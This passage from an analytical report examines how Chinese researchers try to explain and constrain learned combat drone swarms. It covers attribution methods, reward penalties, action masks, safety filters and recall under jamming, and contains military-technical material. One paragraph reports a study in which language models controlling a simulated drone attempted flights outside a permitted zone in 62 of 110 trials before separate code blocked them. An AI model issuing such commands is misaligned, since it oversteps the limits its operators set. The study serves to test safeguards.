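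Like ACE-MAPPO, DRG-MAPPO runs the same network on every aircraft, but it adds an input that identifies the aircraft. This lets the two aircraft behave differently, though a flaw in the shared weights could still affect both. Experiments on sharing have had mixed results. In 2025 tests by Simin Li and colleagues, teams with a shared network were less robust on average, and the researchers suggested that sharing makes a policy more vulnerable when other agents are disturbed. But much of the disadvantage may have come from tasks in which the agents had different jobs, and further analysis found that sharing helped when the agents were identical, as the drones in many swarms are.

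When drones share software, engineers can correct a mistake in all of them with one update, whereas a squadron has to retrain each pilot.

Designers could reduce the risk of all the drones failing in the same way by putting several separately trained policies into one swarm, but this would make the swarm harder to test. There are 231 ways to divide 20 drones among three policies, and the mix will change as the swarm loses drones.

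## Can a commander understand why the swarm acts as it does?

Two drones might leave the formation and fly toward the shore in 3 of every 100 simulated missions. The staff can include that figure in the forecast, but the commander will also want to know why they leave. If they draw enemy fighters away from the rest of the swarm, the behavior may be worth keeping, but if they are responding to false radar targets produced by surf, it will probably happen more often in rough weather.

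An engineer might explain the turn by reporting that the fourteenth input raised the network's score for "turn left". This helps find a faulty sensor or a badly written reward, but the commander needs to know what the turn achieves, what would stop the drones from making it, and what they would do instead. The engineer's explanation can be correct without including any of this information, which is closer to the intelligible reasons in UNIDIR's definition.

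How well people can understand the swarm's actions also depends on how much time they have. Before authorization, testers can replay an engagement with one detail changed and see whether the drones still turn. During a mission, an operator may have only a few seconds to read a short label. Afterward, investigators have time again, but they have only the data the drones recorded, and some of the drones may be lost at sea.

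Feng and colleagues describe strategies learned from data as hard to interpret and poor at generalizing. A Swiss team (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) argues in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* that the lack of explanations limits the use of MARL in sensitive military settings. Most explanation methods concern a single agent, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, so they may explain why one drone turned but not why the swarm split in two. That paper's own method shows each agent's recent decisions and the inputs that influenced them, so analysts can look for patterns over time.

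### Which inputs mattered

Feature attribution divides the responsibility for a decision among the network's inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from a branch of game theory about splitting a team's winnings fairly among its members. The software gives some inputs their real values, replaces the others with typical ones, and records the probability of the action. If S is the set of inputs with real values, v(S) is that probability and n is the number of inputs, the share of input i is

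φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the sum covers every S that leaves out i. This is the average change in the probability when input i gets its real value, over every order in which the inputs could get theirs.

Here is an invented case with two inputs, a missile warning and the distance to the enemy.

| Inputs with real values | Probability of turning away |
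|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Distance only | 0.20 |
| Missile warning only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The missile warning adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.55. The distance has a share of 0.25, and the two shares add up to the increase of 0.80. The 19 inputs of ACE-MAPPO would form 524,288 sets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

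Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Northwestern Polytechnical University want to help the pilot of a crewed aircraft understand why the drones flying with it make their decisions. In *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle collaborative interpretable method for intelligent air combat*, they use a dynamic Bayesian network, which revises its probabilities as new evidence arrives, to analyze the intent behind segments of the flight path and find the key decision points. They then use Shapley values to weigh the inputs at those points, so a pilot would not have to read an explanation of every step.

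The study also describes ten maneuvers by how speed, direction and altitude change. In these descriptions, a barrel roll, a loop and a combat turn differ only in speed, which falls in the roll, rises in the loop, and falls and then rises in the turn. If the software identifies maneuvers from these features alone, a small error in measuring speed could change the name it assigns, and perhaps the intent it reports to the pilot.

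Shapley values don't show the purpose of an action. A share of 0.55 for the missile warning doesn't show whether the aircraft is turning to protect itself or to draw the missile away from its partner. The calculation can also give the network impossible inputs. For example, the software may keep a real missile distance of 4 kilometers but set the missile flag to 0, which means there is no missile. The network's response to this contradictory data is then included in the average.

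Xiong and colleagues checked their explanations in simulation by removing inputs. They also rebuilt the set of inputs and reported that the policy performed as well as before. This is useful evidence, but if they retrained the policy after removing an input, they were testing a new policy, which may have learned to get the same information from another input. A stricter test would freeze the policy and scramble the three inputs with the largest shares, then three chosen at random. If the first change altered 60 percent of the commands and the second 55 percent, the ranking would be a poor guide to which inputs the policy relies on.

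Some designers also use attribution during training. *Optimizing air and missile defense strategies with explainable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a Chinese system in which an upper layer ranks targets and a lower layer handles interceptions. The system's training loop includes signals from two attribution methods. One, LIME, slightly changes the inputs to a single decision and fits a simple formula to the results. If such signals reward a policy for clear explanations, testers can't use that clarity as independent evidence that the explanations are true.

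### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights look easier to interpret because the network computes them itself. Lian, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *A multi-UAV cooperative air combat decision-making method based on spatial-temporal information fusion* that existing MARL methods coordinate aircraft poorly and make the reasons for decisions hard to see. The team comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University, AVIC's Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. Their system uses one set of attention weights to combine the aircraft's observations for the critic, and another to combine information about friends, enemies and earlier moments for the policy.

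As with EMFAC, the critic's weights can explain only a training estimate. The policy's weights affect decisions in flight, but they can still suggest the wrong cause. A weight measures how much of a piece of information the policy combines with the rest, and later layers determine its effect. In this simplified example, the score for "turn left" rises by the weight multiplied by the effect of the information.

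| Information about | Attention weight | Effect on "turn left" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| The missile | 0.2 | 8 | 1.60 |
| The partner | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The missile contributes more than four times as much to the aircraft's turn as the enemy does, but an attention map would highlight the enemy. Since the aircraft does turn toward the nearby enemy, an officer would naturally conclude that it was turning to attack. Testers can discover the missile's larger effect by removing the missile from the recorded scene, then the enemy, and running the same policy each time.

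Explanations based on reward come closer to showing an agent's purpose. *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues) explains an agent's tactics by splitting its expected reward into parts. For instance, turning away might have an expected reward of 6 points for safety and 1 for position, while pressing on has 1 for safety and 4 for position. An officer can then see that the aircraft is giving up position for safety. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (Kar, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward for a simulated fighter's chosen action with the rewards for other actions it could have taken.

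However, the reward contains only the terms that the designers wrote, so an emergent tactic has no term of its own. If an aircraft learned to draw fire away from its partner because this led to more victories, the display would show a higher expected reward for winning but not that the aircraft was acting as a decoy.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Engineers can also record what a policy does and fit readable rules to its choices. A Chinese patent, Hangzhou Eboylamp Electronics' *Deep reinforcement learning air combat game interpretation method and system* (2020), describes the steps. The software runs a trained policy through simulated fights and collects its inputs and decisions. It sorts each input into fuzzy categories, so an enemy 30 kilometers away might count as 0.7 "near" and 0.3 "far". It then builds a decision tree and removes branches that add too little. Each remaining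 path through the tree is a rule, and the software explains a decision by finding the path that matches it.

The 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues at CETC turns a self-play policy into an explainable model. Several inventors appear to be coauthors. The model has 16 features, including whether the aircraft has locked on to its target, whether it is under attack, and the distance to the enemy missile. The policy controls which of five maneuvers the aircraft makes, whether its radar is on, and whether it launches a weapon. An officer could read and question a rule such as "if a missile is attacking and its radar is on, turn directly away".

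The researchers tested both versions against a strategy written by experts.

| Version | Wins (%) | Draws (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Explainable model | 86 | 5 | 9 |

If each version fought 100 times, the difference in losses could be due to chance. But similar results don't show that the two versions make the same decisions. One could win by attacking early and the other by waiting for the expert strategy to make a mistake. To test whether the model is faithful, researchers would have to give both versions the same situations and count how often they choose the same action.

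They would also have to check the most important decisions separately. In a fight of 900 steps with two missile launches, a model that never launches would match the policy's launch decisions 99.8 percent of the time, but it would miss both launches, which are the decisions a commander most wants to understand.

A good argument for flying the tree instead of the network is that the tree's rules would then actually cause the aircraft's actions. The tree had 86 wins and the network 88, so the loss in performance looks small. But the tree's features describe one enemy aircraft and one enemy missile, with no partner aircraft. A tree for a swarm would need many more features, and readable rules alone would not make the swarm predictable.

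A rule can also be less clear than it looks because it may rely on old data. With incomplete information, the CETC policy did best when earlier data replaced the missing values, winning 88 percent of its fights, compared with 76 percent when zeros replaced them. A condition such as "enemy closer than 40 kilometers" may therefore refer to the enemy's earlier position.

### Named commands and their causes

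The Swiss researchers also argue that people can explain their system by analyzing its levels. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an upper policy called the commander tells each aircraft to escape or to attack one of two opponents. In test fights with three aircraft on each side, the best version of the system won 63.7 percent of the time, and 87.1 percent of its commands were to attack.

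The names are easy to read but less informative than they seem. The order is "fight" 87 percent of the time, so an observer could usually guess it without seeing the screen. An officer would be wrong to assume that an aircraft ordered to "escape" will not shoot, because it can still fire and destroy an opponent, although it earns no reward for doing so.

The commands also change quickly. Each lasts at most ten steps, or one second at the simulator's typical step length, and can end sooner if an aircraft goes down. A 3D follow-up, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025), uses the commands "defend", "engage" and "attack", and says the hierarchy supports "structured and explainable reasoning". Its commands last at most 15 low-level steps. If each low-level step is one simulator step of 0.01 seconds,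 the command on screen could change more than six times a second. Nobody could follow the commands live at that rate, though a record of them is useful for reviewing a test.

Designers can have a network choose among maneuvers that pilots already know by name. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes a system that divides decisions among three layers and uses reinforcement learning to choose maneuvers. A pilot can recognize a familiar maneuver and judge whether it suits the situation, but can't tell from its name why the network chose it.

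Role labels in DRG-MAPPO, such as leader and supporter, may have no effect on how an aircraft behaves. The network represents each role as numbers, and people supply the name. Suppose the upper policy makes an aircraft the supporter whenever an enemy is close, and the lower policy flies straight at any close enemy regardless of role. Every recording would then show supporters flying at the enemy, but the enemy's distance would have caused both the label and the flight path.

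To separate the two, testers can freeze a scene and change only the role. If the probability of flying straight is 0.62 for a supporter and 0.61 for a leader, the role has almost no effect in that scene. If the leader's probability is instead 0.15, the role matters. Testers would need to repeat this in many scenes, because a role could affect behavior during the approach but not after missiles are launched.

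The same test works for Wu and colleagues' target assignments. Testers can assign a pursuer a different evader and see whether the pursuer changes course. If it does, the assignment controls the path. To find out why the upper layer chose the original evader, testers would also have to change the upper layer's inputs.

### Decisions put into words

Press reports in 2024 suggested that Chinese scientists had already solved the problem. Chen, in *Breaking the black box*, described an air combat system from Xi'an that explains its decisions and motives to people. iHLS's *No More Blackbox* reported that the system lets AI talk with pilots. The reports probably refer to Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning*, an earlier paper by several members of Xiong's team.

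The method seems less conversational than the reports suggest. According to Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* (2024), the system calculates the importance of decisions and the likelihood of different intentions, then uses these interpretations to adjust the learning algorithm. An experienced pilot can identify errors so that the system avoids repeating them. iHLS reports an almost perfect win rate after 20,000 rounds of training, compared with 90 percent after 50,000 for ordinary "black box" AI. Those figures suggest that the system learns faster, but they don't show that its explanations are true, because a policy can win even if the explanation for every move is false. At the time, the system ran only in ground simulators.

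Another Chinese project uses language in the decision process itself. The Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, which developed the J-20 stealth fighter, worked with Northwestern Polytechnical University on a system that combines a large language model with reinforcement learning. The researchers published it in the *Journal of Detection & Control* in October 2024. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, which relies on the South China Morning Post, describes how it works. Reinforcement learning processes the drone's sensor data, and software converts the result into numerical parameters and then into ordinary language. The language model makes a decision from that text, and more software translates the decision into commands, such as making a jammer create false targets on enemy radar.

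Unlike a commentary written after the fact, the text in this design is part of the path from sensors to action, so testers can edit it and see whether the action changes. If they delete a sentence about an enemy radar and the jammer stays on, that sentence did not cause the decision. They can also check for missing information by changing the sensor data and seeing whether the description changes.

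But the text shows what the language model received, not why it turned on the jammer. The model is itself a large neural network, and the reason it writes may just be a plausible account drawn from its training material. If it writes that it turned on the jammer because a radar in the north had locked on, testers can move the radar to the south, or remove it, and see whether both the reason and the decision change. If only the reason changes, the decision depends on something other than the reason given.

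The Decoder reports that the system can adjust its attack strategy up to ten times per second. At that rate, an operator reading at a normal speed of about four words per second couldn't read even one word per decision. An operator could read a summary every ten seconds, but it would have to omit most of the decisions, and a program would have to choose which ones. The researchers claim that the system makes better combat decisions than reinforcement learning alone or skilled human operators. This is again evidence about performance, and the project was still being tested.

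### Do explanations help people predict?

Commanders should judge an explanation by how well it helps them predict the swarm's behavior. If officers who have studied the explanations can predict the swarm's next move in a new situation better than officers who haven't, they have learned something about the policy from them. None of the air combat work described here appears to have tested this with pilots or officers.

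In *Explainable Basic-Fighter-Maneuver Decision Support Scheme for Piloting Within-Visual-Range Air Combat*, Wang, Tu and colleagues built a network that recommends maneuvers to human pilots and used Shapley values to explain each recommendation. They report that air combat tests supported the scheme. But good recommendations can help a pilot who ignores the explanations, so testing the whole scheme doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

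A system for running the missing experiment already exists. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) connected their trained agents to VR-Forces, a simulation tool that defense organizations use, so that people can fly with or against the agents from a simulator cockpit. The researchers plan to collect feedback from real pilots, mainly to make the agents more realistic.

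Researchers could test explanations by stopping each engagement just before an important decision and asking officers what will happen next and how sure they are. One group would see only the flight paths, while another would also see the explanations. The engagements should include unfamiliar conditions and some of the policy's failures, because an officer can predict routine behavior from habit. With the Swiss commander policy, officers who see the explanations would also have to be right more than 87 percent of the time, because anyone can reach that figure by always answering "fight".

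A third group should receive explanations that sound equally plausible but come from other engagements and are unrelated to the decision. If those officers became as confident as the ones given the real explanations, confidence would not be evidence that an officer understood the swarm.

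## Can limits be set on what a learned swarm does?

A commander who can't predict or explain every move a swarm makes may still accept the swarm if there are things it will never do. Designers can discourage an action with a penalty, but the swarm can still take it. They can also prohibit the action, so that the software blocks it even if the policy selects it. A prohibition is much stronger, though it can still fail if a sensor is wrong or the code has a bug.

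### Penalties as prices

*Light Aircraft Game* (2025) describes a training environment for simulated air combat. An aircraft loses up to 1 point for descending below a danger altitude and up to 1 more for flying too slowly at low altitude, while critical events in the fight bring much larger rewards. If a kill earned 200 points, for example, and the penalties applied at every step, an aircraft would lose at most 40 points over 20 steps of low, slow flight. Flying that way would still increase its expected score whenever it raised the chance of a kill by more than 20 percentage points.

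A paper's wording can make a reward penalty sound like a strict limit. *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms* (2025) refers to a "hard constraint" on the distance between a drone and an obstacle, but relies on a reward term that drops from 1 to 0 when a drone collides. That term discourages collisions without ruling them out.

Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, explain that a penalty for breaking a limit can conflict with other rewards, so even the best possible policy may break the limit. If designers make the penalty very large, the policy may learn to avoid the fight altogether. The penalty also applies only during training, and in flight a network may still break the limit in an unfamiliar situation.

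### A limit on the average

Constrained learning treats safety as a separate quantity. The goal is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected reward, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the most cost the designers will accept. The cost could be the number of seconds a drone spends outside its area. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, describes the most common method, which combines the two quantities into J − λ(J_c − d). The multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost, and training adjusts it along with the policy.

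With d at 2 seconds and λ at 1, a policy that averages 7 seconds outside is 5 seconds over the limit. If training adds a tenth of the excess to λ, it rises to 1.5 and the penalty for straying grows. Once the average drops below 2 seconds, λ falls again. Designers don't have to guess the right penalty, because training adjusts it. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) applies this method to a drone, using a second critic to estimate future cost. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a similar method to several agents and calls the resulting penalty a "safety price".

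Du and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University give every agent its own limits on several kinds of cost. Their training relies on approximations, so an update can produce a policy that breaks the limits. A recovery step then lowers the costs, giving more weight to those furthest over their limits. If one cost is 2 units over its limit, another is 1 unit over and a third is within its limit, the weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

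They tested the method in a simulator with simplified agents and obstacles, and claim in the abstract that it scales well to "a large number of agents", without giving the number. Earlier algorithms, including a constrained version of MAPPO, came with proofs that training would respect the cost limits. But as Du and colleagues point out, the proofs assume state values are known, and in practice a network has to estimate them.

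Even a policy that meets the limit exactly can commit a serious violation on a single mission. An average of 2 seconds outside the area allows 99 missions with no violation and one in which the drone stays outside for 200 seconds. At 180 meters per second, it could fly 36 kilometers in that time. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a version with a separate multiplier for each state, so that a violation near a town can be penalized more heavily than one over open sea. This targets the penalties better, but it still depends on learned estimates of the violations.

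If each of forty drones has a 1 percent chance of violating a limit on a mission, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. But drones running copies of one policy do not fail independently. In the extreme case, all forty make the same mistake together, so the chance of any violation is only 1 percent, but every violation involves all forty drones. Both swarms average 0.4 violations per mission, so a limit on the average cannot distinguish a swarm in which one drone strays every few missions from one that occasionally sends all forty over a town.

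The chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the drones' individual chances, however closely their mistakes are linked. Keeping each drone below 0.025 percent would therefore keep the swarm of forty below 1 percent, but testers would need far more trials to confirm such a low rate.

### Rules that constrain the learner

A learned swarm can be limited by restricting the commands its drones can choose. In action masking, software checks the situation, sets the probability of every forbidden command to zero and rescales the others. For example, a policy might assign a probability of 60 percent to launching a missile, 30 percent to turning left and 10 percent to climbing. If a rule forbids the launch, the probabilities become 75 percent for turning left and 25 percent for climbing. *Integrated Communication and Control for Energy-Efficient UAV Swarms* (2025) uses masks in MARL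 for drones that provide radio service, for instance to prevent two drones from serving the same user. Feng and colleagues' rule against firing at targets out of range works in much the same way.

Masks suit actions with immediate consequences, such as a launch. If an aircraft needs nearly two kilometers to turn, a mask that forbids flying straight only at the boundary comes too late to stop it from crossing.

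The main Chinese study of rules in swarm training comes from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. In *Rule and intelligence coupling constraint training method for UAV swarm confrontation*, Gao, Xiang and colleagues (2023) found it hard to control the drones' speed and attack angle (probably the direction from which a drone approaches its target) accurately with reward signals alone. The journal received the manuscript in February 2021, so the experiments are among the older ones in this field.

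The abstract doesn't explain the difficulty, but one cause may be that slightly exceeding a limit can still raise a drone's total reward, even with a penalty. Suppose a drone should fly no faster than 25 meters per second, and each meter per second above that earns it b points through extra kills. If the designers subtract kx² points for an excess of x, the drone's net gain is bx − kx², which is largest when x = b/(2k). With b at 1 and k at 0.1, the best policy flies 5 meters per second too fast. Raising k to 1 cuts the excess to 0.5, but no value of k brings it to zero. A penalty proportional to the excess could, but only if it outweighed the benefit of speed in every situation, and designers rarely know that benefit in advance.

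Training also rewards whole sequences of actions, so a drone that attacks from a poor angle and wins anyway becomes more likely to attack from that angle again.

Gao and colleagues therefore built rules into the learning process to constrain the drones' actions. Their algorithm, RIC-MADDPG, adds these rules to the multi-agent version of DDPG. For example, a rule could reduce any requested speed above 25 to 25, even if going faster would increase the reward. In each round, the researchers trained the agents, looked for problems in their behavior and wrote rules to prevent those problems before training again.

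In simulation, the red swarm's win rate rose from 53 to 79 percent. The abstract doesn't give the size of the swarm, the number of fights or the list of rules. If each percentage comes from at least 100 fights, the 26-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is good evidence that people can improve a learned swarm by restricting it. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a win rate doesn't show how often the drones broke a limit, and the rules cover only the problems the researchers noticed. A commander would also need to know whether the rules still apply after training. If the designers remove them, the policy will still tend to follow them, but nothing will prevent it from breaking them.

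Later Chinese work combines rules and learning in other ways. Zhang, Zhao and Zhao (2024), from Harbin Engineering University, added a module of rules to help the policy network make decisions, and reported faster and more stable learning (*MADDPG game confrontation algorithm of polyisomer network based on rule coupling*). The rules guide the network's decisions more than they limit them. Li, Li and Ke, from Xi'an Jiaotong University, combined rules and learning in a layered model for defense by a drone swarm (*Design and Verification of UAV Cooperative Defense Strategy Based on Reinforcement Learning*).

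*Bionic Behavior Modeling Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, a Chinese review, distinguishes systems that learn only the settings of fixed, animal-inspired rules from systems that use MARL to generate the rules. Learned settings are easier to limit than learned rules. If engineers write a spacing rule and let training choose a distance between 10 and 30 meters, the policy can't output a spacing of 2 meters.

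### Filters that override the policy

A safety filter is separate code between the policy and the controls. It passes a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one, usually with the closest safe alternative. The filter examines only what each command would do, so it can be used with a policy that is hard to understand.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. For a minimum altitude, h is the height above the floor. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

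rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a constant. With α at 0.1 per second, an aircraft 200 meters above the floor may descend at up to 20 meters per second, and one at 50 meters at up to 5. At the floor it may not descend at all. Engineers have put such functions on the X-62A, the modified F-16 also called VISTA, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

*Autonomous Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (Fang, Zhao and Chen, 2025), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, applies the same idea to a simulated drone formation flying among obstacles. The controller puts safety ahead of formation when the two conflict, adjusting how closely the drones must follow their assigned paths. People designed the whole controller, so the work doesn't show how the filter would perform if a learned policy kept issuing unsafe commands.

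The closest Chinese example with MARL is a system for ground robots from Beijing Jiaotong University. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system screens each command using 36 laser beams that measure distances across the 180 degrees in front of the robot. The software predicts where the robot will be after a short time and draws a safety circle around that position. The command passes if the whole circle is closer to the robot than anything the beams have detected.

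For example, a robot driving at 1 meter per second moves half a meter in half a second. If the safety circle around its predicted position has a radius of 0.3 meters, the circle's far edge is 0.8 meters from where the robot is now. When a beam detects an obstacle at 0.75 meters, h is 0.75 − 0.8 = −0.05, and the filter rejects the command. It then tries different turns and 80 percent of the original speed. Driving straight at the lower speed puts the far edge at 0.7 meters, so h is 0.05 and the command passes.

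Xiao and colleagues tested the system on real robots and describe the filter as a strict guarantee for one step. The next step could still begin in a position with no safe option, for instance in a narrowing passage. The beams don't cover the area behind the robot, and they measure only another robot's current position, which may change within half a second. A wheeled robot can slow down while it looks for a way out, but a fixed-wing drone that slows too much will stall.

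*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) addresses vehicles that can't slow down much. In its simulation, a team crosses a region with several forbidden zones, and each agent must stay between 80 and 100 percent of its top speed. The paper's filter relies on a backup controller that can take over and keep an agent on a safe path from then on. The filter was the only method tested that had no violations, but the simulation did not check whether the agents would hit one another.

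Collisions within a swarm are harder to filter because each drone needs recent information about its neighbors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports 140 outdoor flights in six swarm deployments. Its drones check for possible collisions using reachability analysis, which calculates the positions a vehicle could reach over a short period. The paper measures computing times and broadcast delays, which force a tradeoff between the size of the swarm, how far ahead the drones check and how often they check. A drone flying at 20 meters per second moves 10 meters in half a second, so slower position reports require wider gaps between drones. These flights are better evidence than a simulation that filters can work on real hardware, but they concern collisions, not the choice of targets.

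### Proofs for small systems

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output will stay within a limit for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody tested. For example, if a network's output is 2x − y and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the output must lie between −1 and 2. This proves without any trials that it can't exceed a limit of 3.

The method can also produce a range that is too wide. If x and y are always equal, the output is x and never exceeds 1, but treating the inputs separately still gives a range from −1 to 2. In a network with many layers, this excess width can grow until the proof no longer rules out a dangerous command that the network would never produce.

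Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify that a neural controller would keep a drone close to a planned path. Their British and Irish study, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, concerned drones a few centimeters across that glide like winged seeds. The training methods they examined made the controllers more robust, but the researchers called the methods "limited in scope and usefulness".

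Proofs for swarms are harder still because the possible situations and joint actions multiply with each added drone. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) warns that making each drone safe on its own is not enough to make a swarm safe, because one failure can set off others. *Survey on Safety and Security Control and Learning in Multi-robot Systems*, a Chinese review that includes uncrewed combat among its applications, lists scalability, uncertainty and the tradeoff between safety and performance among the main obstacles. Chinese researchers do not appear to have published a proof that covers an entire learned combat swarm. Engineers can more realistically verify a small, ordinary filter and leave the policy unproven, but the proof then depends on the filter's model of the aircraft.

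### Area, time and type of target

A time limit is the easiest mission limit to enforce because a drone needs only a clock to stop its attack after, for example, fifteen minutes. It does not have to receive a message or recognize anything. The designers still have to decide what an armed drone does next, and whether there is a safe place for it to land or crash.

An area limit depends on accurate figures for the drone's position and turning radius. A drone with a turning radius of 1.9 kilometers that flies straight at the boundary must start turning at least 1.9 kilometers before it. If the real aircraft needs 2.8 kilometers, it will end up about 900 meters outside even though the filter worked as written. Errors in satellite navigation, including those an enemy causes, require a further margin. The limit must also account for weapons, because a drone inside the boundary can fire a missile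 across it.

A geographic limit enforced by separate code can still block commands that the decision-making software should not have issued. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) tested language models controlling a simulated drone in 110 trials that called for a flight outside the permitted zone. The models declined in 48 trials and attempted the flight in the other 62, but the separate code blocked every attempt and the drone never left the zone. Language models are not MARL policies, but this check doesn't depend on what produced the command.

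Limits on the type of target are weaker because they depend on recognition. A filter can block every launch except those against warships, but it will allow a launch against a ferry if the recognition software labels the ferry as a warship. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that designers should build safety into the whole system for cooperation instead of adding a separate check at the end. This criticism is sound for target recognition, where a final check often uses the same mistaken data. A separate check has an advantage for altitude, area and time limits because engineers can test it alone and keep it unchanged when they retrain the policy.

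### Recall when communications fail

A recall order works only if it reaches the drones and they can tell that it is genuine, and neither is certain in combat. *Secure communication technologies for UAV swarm* (Dai, Huang et al., 2025), whose lead author works at a CETC institute, describes threats to a swarm's communication, authentication and identification in an open radio environment. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (2025), a Chinese review, adds that interference can affect communications, sensing and control together. A jammed drone may therefore miss the order to return and have trouble finding its way back.

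As with messages between drones, a recall broadcast that has a 90 percent chance of reaching each drone will rarely reach all forty. With three independent broadcasts, the chance that every drone receives at least one rises to about 96 percent, but a jammer that blocks the first will probably block the next two. If only 36 drones turn back, the remaining four continue with a policy trained for a much larger group, which can create a new problem.

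Designers can reverse the default so that each drone continues only while it keeps receiving permission, and stops attacking and goes home after, say, two minutes without any. Recall would then work even under complete jamming, though at 30 meters per second a drone could fly another 3.6 kilometers before turning back. However, an enemy could also end the attack by jamming it for two minutes.

The PLA may be reluctant to require drones to return when they lose contact, since it wants drones that can fight through jamming. A compromise would let drones that lose contact defend themselves or keep searching but not begin new attacks. In any version, ordinary code should enforce the return, because a policy trained to win may not have learned to go home. The rule would not cover missiles already in flight unless they had their own recall system. Chinese researchers do not appear to have published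 a test of whether a learned swarm obeys recall under jamming.

### When every drone obeys

Each drone can stay within all of these limits while the swarm does something nobody approved. *集群系统智能协同IOODA技术体系架构与关键技术* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese review of swarm technology, describes complex group behavior as the product of information exchanged among a limited number of neighbors. No individual drone needs to receive information about the group's overall effect.

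A filter that checks one drone at a time can miss harm that the drones cause together. Forty drones could all obey a rule to stay at least 200 meters from a ferry and still surround it so that it can't leave. Each drone could also keep its jammer below a permitted power of 1 watt, while forty jammers at similar distances put up to 40 times as much power into a harbor's emergency radio channel as one would.

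Designers can set a limit for the whole swarm, but the drones must then share information to stay within it. If the swarm may fire eight missiles in total and has fired seven, two drones that are out of contact may each conclude that one shot remains and fire, bringing the total to nine. Designers can prevent this without relying on communication by authorizing eight drones before takeoff to fire one missile each. This makes the swarm less flexible, because the authorized drones may be lost or in the wrong place.

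This works only for effects that someone thought to count. Limits can also conflict. A drone might have to leave its area to avoid a collision, and its turn might force a neighbor to turn too, until several drones are outside. Designers must decide beforehand which limit takes priority, then test the filters on the whole swarm.

### The cost in performance

The effect of safety rules on performance varies across the studies. In *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025), a learning program positioned a swarm to maintain its radio links under three sets of rules. It performed best when collisions were allowed. When only the final positions had to be free of collisions, it met that requirement and kept communications stable. Performance fell when collisions were prohibited along the entire path, although the program still found workable routes.

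The NUDT swarm, by contrast, won more often with rules than without, possibly because its rules removed choices that would have hurt its chances anyway. A ban on collisions along the way also removes useful shortcuts. Limits that protect civilians are likely to be more like the ban, since an enemy may retreat over a town because the swarm can't follow.

An enemy can exploit filters too. If a swarm always gives way to approaching aircraft, a few cheap drones flying straight at it could push it off course or against its boundary. Tests against opponents trained to beat the policy would miss this weakness unless the filter was on while those opponents were trained.

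The designers also have to choose whether to train the policy with the filter running. If they train without it, the filter's corrections will later put the drones in situations they haven't practiced. If they train with it, the policy may learn to output unsafe commands routinely because the filter always replaces them, which makes any gap in the filter more dangerous. Testers can detect this reliance by recording every correction. A swarm that finishes 1,000 simulated missions without a violation after 20 corrections is much less exposed to a gap in the filter than one that needed 200,000.

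## What do Chinese military writers and officials say must be known before use?

Someone has to decide how many trials a swarm with learned behavior needs before it flies, and how many corrections by its safety filter are too many. No public Chinese document appears to set either standard. According to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, no Chinese law or white paper even defines "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for war built around AI and autonomous machines.

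Much of the open debate takes place in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. Its forum pages carry articles by officers and researchers, who often argue for changes that the PLA may never make. The articles are good evidence of what military people can say in public, but not of what regulations require.

### The case for swarms that decide for themselves

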